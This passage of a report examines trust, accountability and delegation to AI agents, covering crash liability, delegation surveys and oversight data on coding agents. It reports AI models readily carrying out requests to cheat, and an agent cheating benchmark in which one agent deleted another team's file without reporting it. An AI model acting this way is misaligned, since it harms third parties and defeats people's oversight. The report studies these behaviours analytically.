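Wilkins also tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is in the room. Forty people played a simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in the scores of both the player and the machine. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, the intended measure of accountability. The belief that somebody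 was recording the game could therefore explain the results just as well as the expectation of an interview.

What people are held accountable for can affect their performance over a longer period. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a ten-month tournament with more than 1,000 forecasters. Those held accountable for accuracy became more accurate than those held accountable for using good methods, and the gap grew over time. But those held accountable for their methods shared knowledge more effectively, which made observers more accurate. The tournament did not test automation, so it offers only indirect guidance to a hospital or bank that wants its staff to check an algorithm.

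Reminding people that they are responsible may not make them check an automated system more. In an experiment with an AI-based dashboard, telling people about the system's errors led them to check more, but telling them about their own responsibility did not.

### Blaming the nearest human

A person can also end up answering for a machine she barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb moral and legal blame in a similar way, but that this protects the technology and the company behind it.

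Elish based the idea on well-known accidents and how journalists covered them, including the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall they never recovered from. All 228 people on board died. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, the problem Bainbridge had described in 1983.

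We cannot tell from a few famous accidents how often operators take too much of the blame. To decide whether a particular operator was a crumple zone, we also need to know how much she could have done to prevent the accident.

The 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona, is a difficult case. On the night of 18 March, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path, partly because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving, and relied on the safety driver to step in. Vasquez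 was looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, until about a second before the crash.

The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures, weak supervision of its drivers and a failure to guard against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

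This outcome partly fits Elish's description, since the only person convicted was the one who sat nearest to the machine. But Vasquez had some real control. The investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the state may blame a person for failing to prevent a crash only if it can reasonably expect people to foresee the danger and react to it. If people typically lack the attention and speed to do so, a conviction falsely labels someone a wrongdoer, which is unfair even if the sentence is light. Blame would therefore be justified only if ordinary people, and not just an ideal driver, could stay alert for hours in a car that rarely needs them. The experiments on monitoring suggest that many cannot. A prosecutor could reply that choosing to stream a show is different from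 a lapse of attention.

### How people divide blame

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which people judged descriptions of crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary and a secondary driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, people blamed the machine less.

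Participants in these experiments may even blame a driver who could not have prevented the crash. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports that people seem to hold the driver of a partly automated car primarily responsible, although drivers often struggle to take over immediately when the automation fails.

But Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found the opposite bias. In two studies, people considered a situation's difficulty when assigning blame, but still blamed an automated vehicle more than a human driver. They did so even though some situations could be harder for the machine and others for the human.

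These findings are compatible because the researchers made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared a self-driving car with one driven by a person. Awad and colleagues compared a person and a machine in the same car, where the human can take the blame. People may therefore blame a robotaxi company more than they would blame a human driver for the same mistake, and blame a company that sells partly automated cars less than it deserves.

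If so, people who want to stay in charge of an automated car face a legal risk as well as a physical one, because the person supervising the car is the obvious person to blame. That may also give manufacturers a reason to keep a human nominally in control.

Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might not hold manufacturers sufficiently responsible for faulty automation in shared-control cars, and that national safety rules might be needed as well. But their participants judged short descriptions that made clear who had made a mistake. Jurors hear days or weeks of evidence, including how the company designed and advertised its system.

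### Cheating through a machine

A person who wants to do something dishonest may prefer that nobody clearly answers for it, although most of the worry about accountability rests on the assumption that people want somebody to answer for what a machine does. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them.

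They used a die-rolling task. A participant saw the result of each of ten rolls in private and earned one cent for every point she reported, so reporting a six paid six cents. An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, and a person who always reported a six would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways:

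| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People asked for lies more often when they could do so less explicitly. Someone who turns the dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when I roll a two", so she may find it easier to think of herself as honest. The researchers had not expected the drop from 95% to 75% among people who gave the machine exact rules, because those people had to spell out their lies.

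The 15% figure needs some care because Köbis and colleagues counted any dial setting short of "maximize accuracy", even one notch away, as at least partial cheating. Participants might also have thought that a setting supplied by the researchers was legitimate. The main findings held when the researchers changed the labels and, separately, when they analysed the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories. But the sums were tiny, and people might behave differently if their jobs or reputations were at stake.

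This is strong evidence that delegation makes dishonesty easier, but weaker evidence that people choose to delegate because it dilutes their responsibility. In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. The researchers expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half did so with every kind of instruction.

Other experiments do suggest that some people look for ways to avoid responsibility. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine instead of a person, and dishonest people preferred to deal with the machine. It also cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber on sharing money, in which people tended to hire the human agents who would give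 the least away. This let them keep more money without making the selfish decision themselves.

Delegation can also make people behave better. The same paper reports that delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative in a group task in which members pay into a shared fund and may all lose money if it falls short. This may be because people who instruct an agent in advance must commit to a plan and can't respond to each selfish move by another player.

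Köbis and colleagues also compared machines with human agents by asking 390 people to write instructions for both in ordinary language. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. The main difference was that when the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, about half of the human agents refused, even though they were paid to comply, while the AI models overwhelmingly obeyed.

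A dishonest person who hires someone else therefore runs a considerable risk of refusal, which using a machine can remove. The researchers found similar problems in an experiment on tax evasion. The most effective safeguard was a strongly worded ban on the specific kind of cheating, placed in the user's message, but this is hard to use widely because someone has to anticipate each kind. The models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so current models may comply at different rates.

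### Liability in Britain, the European Union and Florida

Legislators and courts have assigned liability in different ways. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns much of it in advance. A company must take responsibility for how a self-driving car behaves before the government will authorise the car for use. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light. She must still take over when the car signals her to, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates people injured by an insured self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from the company at fault.

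The immunity reduces the risk that the user will become a moral crumple zone, but it would not protect a safety driver like Vasquez, who was testing a car that the government had not yet authorised.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes one too difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. If an AI agent bought the wrong airline ticket, the traveller would have to rely on other laws or on her contract.

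In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had admitted he was distracted and had settled separately with the victims, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

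The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The split is consistent with Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame the machine less than the driver when both err. The punitive damages don't fit their fear that juries might be too lenient on carmakers, perhaps because the jurors were judging the company's conduct as well as the car's.

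Insurance Journal reported that in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and in July several groups asked the appeals court to intervene. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief objecting that the verdict would create a duty to add features that are not standard in cars. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that limit were based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall from $200 million to about $130 million. In August the Chamber still listed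 the appeal as pending.

| | British Act | EU directive | Florida verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who answers for the machine** | The company responsible for the authorised car | The manufacturer, including a software maker | Tesla, for a third of the fault |
| **What happens to the driver** | Immunity for how the car drives itself | Left to other laws | Two-thirds of the fault |
| **Position in early December 2026** | Passed in 2024, with full introduction planned for late 2027 | Applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 | Upheld by the trial judge and under appeal |

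The three states argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation. Electrek replies that a large award makes a company finally pay for overselling its system. A fair award depends partly on how many victims never win a case. Tesla's total bill of $243 million is about 5.7 times its share of the compensation. If only about 18% of comparable crashes led to awards on this scale, the total would roughly match the harm Tesla caused in all of them. If most victims won such awards, Tesla would pay far more than the harm it caused, although punitive damages are also meant to punish.

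Victims may need a company's data to win their case. According to Electrek, Tesla told the victims' side that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it, and the judge penalised Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. Under the European disclosure rules, a court can presume that a product was defective if its manufacturer withholds evidence it has been ordered to produce.

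### Whether clear liability makes people more willing

There is little direct evidence that clear liability makes people accept automation. The Texans in Ardary's report wanted companies to be accountable for their self-driving cars, but people can support such a rule without becoming more willing to ride. A better test would describe the same car to everyone, randomly vary who pays after a crash, and then offer people a ride. The second study by Köbis and colleagues comes somewhat closer. It varied how easily people could avoid moral responsibility and found that this made little difference to how many people delegated, but the study did not involve legal liability or physical danger.

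Air travel gives some reason to doubt that liability matters much when people fear for their lives. Under the Montreal Convention, which covers most international flights, an airline must pay compensation up to a fixed limit if a passenger dies in an accident on board, even if the airline was not at fault. The same rule would apply to an aircraft without a pilot, yet most passengers say they would refuse to board one. They may not know the rule, and money paid to their families would not help them. But people ride elevators even though they presumably know just as little about who would compensate them.

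Liability should matter more when money can make up for the loss. For the traveller with the non-refundable ticket, a mistake costs $1,500. Her expected cost is $35 if she books it herself and $60 if she leaves it to an AI agent. If the agent's provider promises to refund every mistake, her expected loss falls to zero and she has good reason to delegate. But the refund doesn't make the agent more accurate, and the provider now bears the $60 expected loss. She also has no financial reason to check the booking, although a 12-minute check would reduce the combined cost of checking and mistakes to $19.

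Liability can make the agent safer if it gives the provider a reason to improve it. Suppose the provider could cut the error rate from 4% to 1% by spending an extra $10 on each booking. It would save an average of $45 per booking in refunds, more than the improvement costs. But if customers had to prove that the agent was at fault, and only one in ten succeeded, the provider would save just $4.50 and would have no financial reason to improve the agent. A traveller who knew only that the provider accepted liability might still let the agent buy her ticket. Her expected loss would be $54, which is $19 more than if she had booked it herself.

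## What people hand over to AI agents, 2019 to 2026

People consider more than money when they decide what to delegate to AI agents. In 2019, when few people had used anything like today's agents, the computer scientists Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan proposed a framework based on four factors. Motivation is how much a person wants to do the task herself, for instance because she enjoys it. Difficulty is the effort and skill the task demands. Risk is what could go wrong and how much it would matter. Trust is her belief that the AI can do the task well and will act in her interests. Someone might hand over her tax return, which is dull and difficult, but insist on writing her daughter's birthday card herself, even though an AI could do it easily and safely.

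Lubars and Tan surveyed people about 100 tasks. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) reports that people strongly preferred AI that assists a human over AI that takes full control, and that trust was the factor most closely related to their preferences.

In 2025 Yijia Shao and colleagues asked similar questions about paid work, covering 844 tasks from 104 American occupations. According to the summary in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an AI agent, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. They may have wanted this because they enjoy their tasks or want to protect their jobs, and not necessarily because they trust agents too little.

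### Which everyday tasks people would delegate

Wheeler and colleagues extended these questions to life outside work. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine domains, and each person judged one randomly chosen scenario from every domain. The researchers could therefore see how the same person's preferences changed across domains.

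The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Answers ran from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount):

| Domain | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Most people wanted something between full automation and none. In only 15% of all answers did people give the AI the entire task, and in 16% they gave it nothing. People disagreed widely in some domains, which the averages don't show. Personal finance averaged near the middle of the scale, but 18.7% of answers on it were "none" and 17% were "the entire amount".

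The researchers then estimated how each factor related to the desire for automation, holding the others constant. Trust had the strongest relationship. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, went with a desire for about 0.47 points more automation. People who had already used AI for a task wanted 0.16 points more automation of it. People wanted more if they expected to save money, and less if they worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling. That worry is close to what Lubars and Tan meant by motivation.

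Trust can explain only part of why people are more reluctant to hand over emotional support than travel. Average trust in the agent was 3.32 for travel and 2.49 for mental health. If each point of trust really adds 0.47 points of automation, the difference in trust accounts for about 0.39 of the 0.89 points that separate the two domains in the table.

It is also unclear whether trust makes people delegate. Respondents reported their trust and their preferences at the same time, about hypothetical tasks, and someone who wants to be rid of a chore may come to trust the agent for that reason. The finding on prior use supports the familiarity hypothesis, and *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?* (Webster, 2026) also reports that experience with AI predicts who is ready to hand over control. But people who are already willing to hand over control may be more likely to try AI in the first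 place. The same kind of self-selection could explain the findings about people who had ridden in driverless cars.

Concern about privacy had almost no relationship with the desire for automation once the researchers controlled for the other factors. People were equally worried about privacy in mental health and personal finance (3.32 out of 5 in both), yet they would hand over much more of their finances. Privacy could still matter indirectly. Someone who fears that an agent will share her bank records may trust it less, and an analysis that holds trust constant would not show this effect.

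Respondents who were open to some automation also described how they wanted the AI to do the task. About 66% of the usable answers asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned approving, reviewing or overriding what the AI did, so the evidence that people want the final say is thinner than this conclusion suggests. The question did not ask about approval, however, so others may have taken it for granted.

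People would pay little for any of this help. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to automate a task, and 30.5% of answers were zero. Respondents who trusted the AI more were more likely to pay something, but among those willing to pay, trust did not predict how much they would pay.

### How the question and the sponsor affect the answer

Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were unusually comfortable with AI. More than half used language models at least once a day, and 62% had a positive attitude to AI. The general public is more cautious. In October 2026, the market research firm Conjointly ran the Australian survey that Laguilles reported. Half of its respondents would not let an agent do any of the ten tasks unchecked, and only 8% would let one book flights or holidays, although travel was the domain where Wheeler and colleagues found the most enthusiasm.

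This difference comes partly from who was sampled. In Australia, 38% of people under 30 would consider using a personal agent, compared with 12% of people over 55, and more than half of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were under 35. Nationality mattered less than age. When Conjointly asked 1,385 Americans the same questions, 40% would not let an agent do any of the tasks unchecked.

The questions also differ. Someone who wants an AI to do "a lot" of her travel planning may still expect to approve the booking. Wheeler and colleagues would count her as fairly keen on automation, but Conjointly would count her as refusing, because it asked only about tasks the agent would do without approval.

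Among the Australians, 7% would let an agent make a purchase, but 19% would let it negotiate a lower bill, slightly more than would let it reserve a restaurant table. A failed negotiation presumably leaves the user paying the old price, while a mistaken purchase leaves her worse off. People therefore seem to have considered what they could lose, as the simple rule for delegation recommends, and not just whether money was involved.

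A survey's headline can also depend on how the researchers combine the answers. If half of Australians would allow none of the ten tasks, the other half would allow at least one, and a company that sells agents could truthfully use that as its headline. The share who would allow at least one task can also rise with the length of the list. Suppose 10% of people would delegate each task. If they are the same people each time, 10% would delegate at least one task, however long the list. If each task appeals to an independently chosen random tenth of the population, 65% would delegate at least one of ten tasks, and 88% at least one of twenty.

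Companies with a commercial interest in AI have published much higher figures than Conjointly's. Adobe, which sells AI tools to marketers, reported that 83% of consumers would trust a specialised agent to handle specific financial tasks without human oversight, though only 23% used AI to manage their finances. Google reported that more than half of Australian consumers would trust a shopping agent built by Google. The comparison with a best friend came from the consultancy Accenture, which surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries in January 2026, according to Chain Store Age. TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* also gave Accenture's much lower figure for letting an agent complete a transaction. PYMNTS's *Everyday Planning and Shopping Lead Consumer Shift to AI Assistants* reported an intermediate figure from a survey of 2,113 US adults.

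| Reported by | What people said they would accept | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | A specialised agent handling specific financial tasks without oversight | 83% |
| TechRadar, on Accenture | A personal agent over a best friend to make a purchase | 74% |
| Google | A shopping agent built by Google | Over 50% |
| PYMNTS | An assistant managing certain personal tasks independently | About 30% |
| TechRadar, on Accenture | An agent completing a transaction | 9% |
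| Laguilles, on Conjointly | An agent making a purchase without approval | 7% |

The two Accenture figures come from the same survey, so differences in sponsor or sample can't explain the gap between them. A person can prefer an agent to a friend without trusting it much, since she might not want either of them to do her shopping. The word "specialised" in Adobe's question may also lead respondents to imagine a competent agent, and people who know Google already have an opinion of it.

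A sponsor can get an attractive result without falsifying anything, by choosing which question to ask and which answer to put in the headline. But readers cannot tell from the table how much difference the sponsor makes, because the countries, dates and questions also vary. To measure that, researchers would have to give randomly chosen people different versions of the same survey.

Surveys of actual use have similar problems. EY (2026) found that 16% of people globally said that in the past six months they had used AI that acted for them without human intervention, and that 11% let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks. Yet 9% said they had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi, almost twice the share of Americans who told Pew they had ever ridden in one. Robotaxis in China might explain some of the gap, but some respondents may have counted ordinary driver assistance, and others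 may have counted a standing bank transfer as AI. Telsyte's *Four in five AI users now engage monthly* reported that 27% of Australian AI users had used AI to complete tasks for them. Its examples include product comparisons, which leave the decision to the user.

Americans have come to use AI more without trusting it more. *Americans are using AI, but they still don't trust it* (Lee, 2025) describes 14 surveys of Americans between June 2023 and December 2025, in which use rose but fear did not fall. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Morning Consult, 2026) found that the share of Americans who did not trust AI at all had risen by nine points in about a year, to 36%.

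### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Usage records don't depend on people accurately reporting what they do. Some of the most detailed come from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it normally asked for permission before acting, but users could choose to approve everything automatically.

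Users relied on automatic approval more as they gained experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that begins with the user's instruction and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

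Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. In its view, new users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was more skeptical and reported that experienced users did not intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but the agent still finished more than 90% of turns without an interruption.

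Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of oversight. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. A user who interrupts to say which database she meant is directing the work but may not be watching for dangerous actions.

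Anthropic examined actions taken by agents that other companies had built on its models. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. A complex task can take hundreds of steps, and few people would want to approve each one. Anthropic used its own AI to classify the actions and found that the AI sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower. Most of the actions carried little risk, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

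### What an approval means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users who did receive permission requests approved 97% of them, and that 62% had at some point turned off the requests or told the agent to stop asking about a whole class of commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in making human review look weak.

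A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review. If three requests in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who read every request and rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.7% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they did not approve everything. But a plan gives the user more to object to. She may reject one because she prefers a different approach, while she would rarely have a preference about a request to list the files in a folder.

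Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of carelessness. While the testers worked on a coding project, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the normal permission requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. But they were not working on their own code, and many may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The experiment therefore shows that people often approve dangerous commands when they have little to lose, but the rate could be quite different for a programmer who might delete her employer's data.

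The decline over a session could have several causes. A tester might stop reading because she is tired, or because clicking "approve" has become a habit. She might also have learned from 50 harmless requests that the next one is probably harmless, like the operators who became complacent about reliable machines. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by giving some testers a break, which should relieve fatigue but not erase what they have learned about the agent. Another possible explanation is that the testers who had seen 50 requests were the ones who worked fastest and read least from the beginning.

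These explanations imply different things about trust. A programmer who approves everything because the agent has made no serious mistakes in a year may trust it about as much as they should. Another who is too tired to read the requests may not trust the agent at all. Both would appear in the records as approving at least 97% of requests.

### Whether experience changes people

The rise in automatic approval from 20% to more than 40% also does not prove that anyone became more trusting. People who keep using an agent for hundreds of sessions are likely to have liked it from the start. For example, 20% of new users might always approve everything automatically while the rest never do. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of the people who do, even though nobody changed.

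The users who reached 750 sessions were certainly unusual, averaging about five sessions a day. Anthropic published its comparison on 18 February 2026 and included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Typical users were also heavy users, averaging 20 hours a week on Claude Code according to another Anthropic report. Following the same individuals from their first session would show how much of the rise came from people changing their behaviour.

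The product's design is another possible cause. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default, so a new user might have been happy to let it work alone but not known how to change the setting. Experienced users may also have used it for different tasks. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities and warns that programming may be a special case. A programmer can test code before using it, but someone who asks an agent for legal advice may have no easy way to check the answer.

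### Delegating a deletion or an email

Two experiments with students tested whether people hold back from using an agent when its action is risky. Dizon and colleagues gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks on an experimental website, such as creating a post or deleting a user. One group of 25 could choose between an AI assistant and the ordinary menus. The researchers told another 25 to rely on the assistant as much as possible and gave the remaining 23 no assistant.

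Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39 messages for each deletion, about the same as for each lookup, and 0.25 for each update. These differences were not statistically significant, although students who were cautious about risk should have used the assistant least for deletions. About half of the variation in use came from differences between students. Even instructing them to rely on the assistant raised average use only modestly.

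Dizon and colleagues call their result on risk inconclusive because the number of messages doesn't show whether a request was careful. A student might also need two messages to delete the right post and only one to edit her profile. The students also had little reason to care if the assistant deleted the wrong user, because the website was built for an experiment.

Students told to rely on the assistant made 5.7 clicks per task, compared with 10 for students without it, but took about as long to finish. People may therefore delegate to avoid effort even when they would be just as fast on their own.

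Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, found much stronger objections to one kind of action. They asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting:

| Task | Success (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) | Wanted it to ask first (out of 5) |
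|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

When describing the most confusing or risky part of the task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Most still thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts the result but regrets that the agent acted without authorisation.

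The students wanted a chance to intervene, which supports the perceived-controllability hypothesis. The size of the stakes does not explain the pattern. Submitting the wrong assignment could have lowered a student's grade, but the agent only recommended a file, and she could check it before submitting it. The email reached another person and could not be unsent. EY (2026) found a similar pattern in Australia and New Zealand, where people were most willing to let AI act alone on routine, reversible tasks.

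The lost trust may also partly reflect poor work, since students rated the agent least successful on the email task. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways. Emailing a professor is a social act, and students might have worried more about embarrassment than about being unable to undo it. The researchers also inferred regret from the students' comments and their wish for the agent to ask first, rather than measuring it directly in the questionnaires.

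One student explicitly told OpenClaw to send the email, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them. The student's instruction and questionnaire answer, taken separately, suggest opposite conclusions about whether the student was willing to delegate the whole task.

Of the 20 students, 18 considered the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none ruled out using it, and most would use it in future with the right safeguards. They might feel differently about approval requests after answering thousands of them. They had watched the agent send one email, whereas a programmer using Claude Code could face dozens or even hundreds of requests a day.

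### Personal agents for the general public

Students and programmers may soon be a small minority of the people who use agents. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. In October, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in the first month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. OpenAI didn't open them to subscribers paying $20 a month until 2 December, according to Fortune, so it is too early to judge how widely people will use them.

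Muse's ten million accounts are a fast start, but they equal only about 3% of adults in the two countries. In Conjointly's American survey, 32% of respondents said they would consider using a personal agent. Many more people have therefore expressed interest in such an agent than have signed up for Muse so far. This comparison does not show the familiar pattern of people using AI more than their stated caution would suggest.

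Setting up an account also does not mean handing over much control. CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* points out that personal agents can do more when people give them more access. Telsyte found that only 32% of Australians were comfortable letting AI use their calendar and 24% their email. A user who connects neither may find that her agent can do little and give up on it before learning whether she could have trusted it with more. If Meta and OpenAI published how many users connect a payment card and how many purchases their agents complete without asking, it would be much clearer how much control people hand over.

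## Where trust in AI agents may go wrong and how oversight can respond

The table uses familiarity, perceived controllability, dread and accountability to predict which of five kinds of agent people will trust too little or too much. The predictions in the last column are inferences from evidence about other technologies. Surveys and usage records support only parts of them.

| Agent's task | Familiarity | Perceived controllability | Dread | Who answers for failures | Prediction (inference) |
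|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | High among programmers | High, since they can interrupt and often undo | Low | Usually the programmer or employer | Over-trust |
| Email and purchases | High with the task, low with delegating it | High until the agent sends or pays | Low | Often unclear | Under-trust at first, over-trust with use |
| Medical prescribing | High with doctors, low with AI | Low | Moderate to high | The company, in Utah's acne pilot | Under-trust for simple cases, warranted caution for complex ones |
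| Driving | High with driving, low with robotaxis | High at the wheel, low in a robotaxi | High | Varies by country and by level of automation | Under-trust of robotaxis with good records, over-trust of partial automation |
| Weapons | Low | Low for the public | High | Unclear | Warranted caution |

The explanations sometimes conflict, and for email the prediction changes over time. A woman who writes 40 emails a day is confident in her own judgment, so she may be reluctant to let an agent write them. After the agent has written good drafts for a few months, she may stop reading them.

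People have good reason to be cautious about automated weapons, because mistakes can kill civilians and the public has little evidence of how reliable the systems are. A weapon's operators could still trust it too much. In 2003 an American Patriot missile system mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The Patriot crew, who had very little time to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

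Coding, email and purchasing agents seem the most likely to escape scrutiny because they work inside programs people already use, have a stop button and rarely provoke instinctive fear. But an agent can pay a fraudulent invoice, send a confidential file to the wrong customer or delete a company's records in seconds, and the stop button doesn't help afterwards. People who judge these agents by gut feeling may check them too little where the harm is large or hard to reverse.

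### How often agents cheat

Whether people check too little depends partly on how often agents misbehave. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating as tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

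The cheating test covers 20 models, and the results vary widely. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's own page, Faisal's article and Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
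| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so no single level of trust could suit all AI agents. Brand is not a much better guide, since the rates for two of Google's models differ by more than 50 percentage points.

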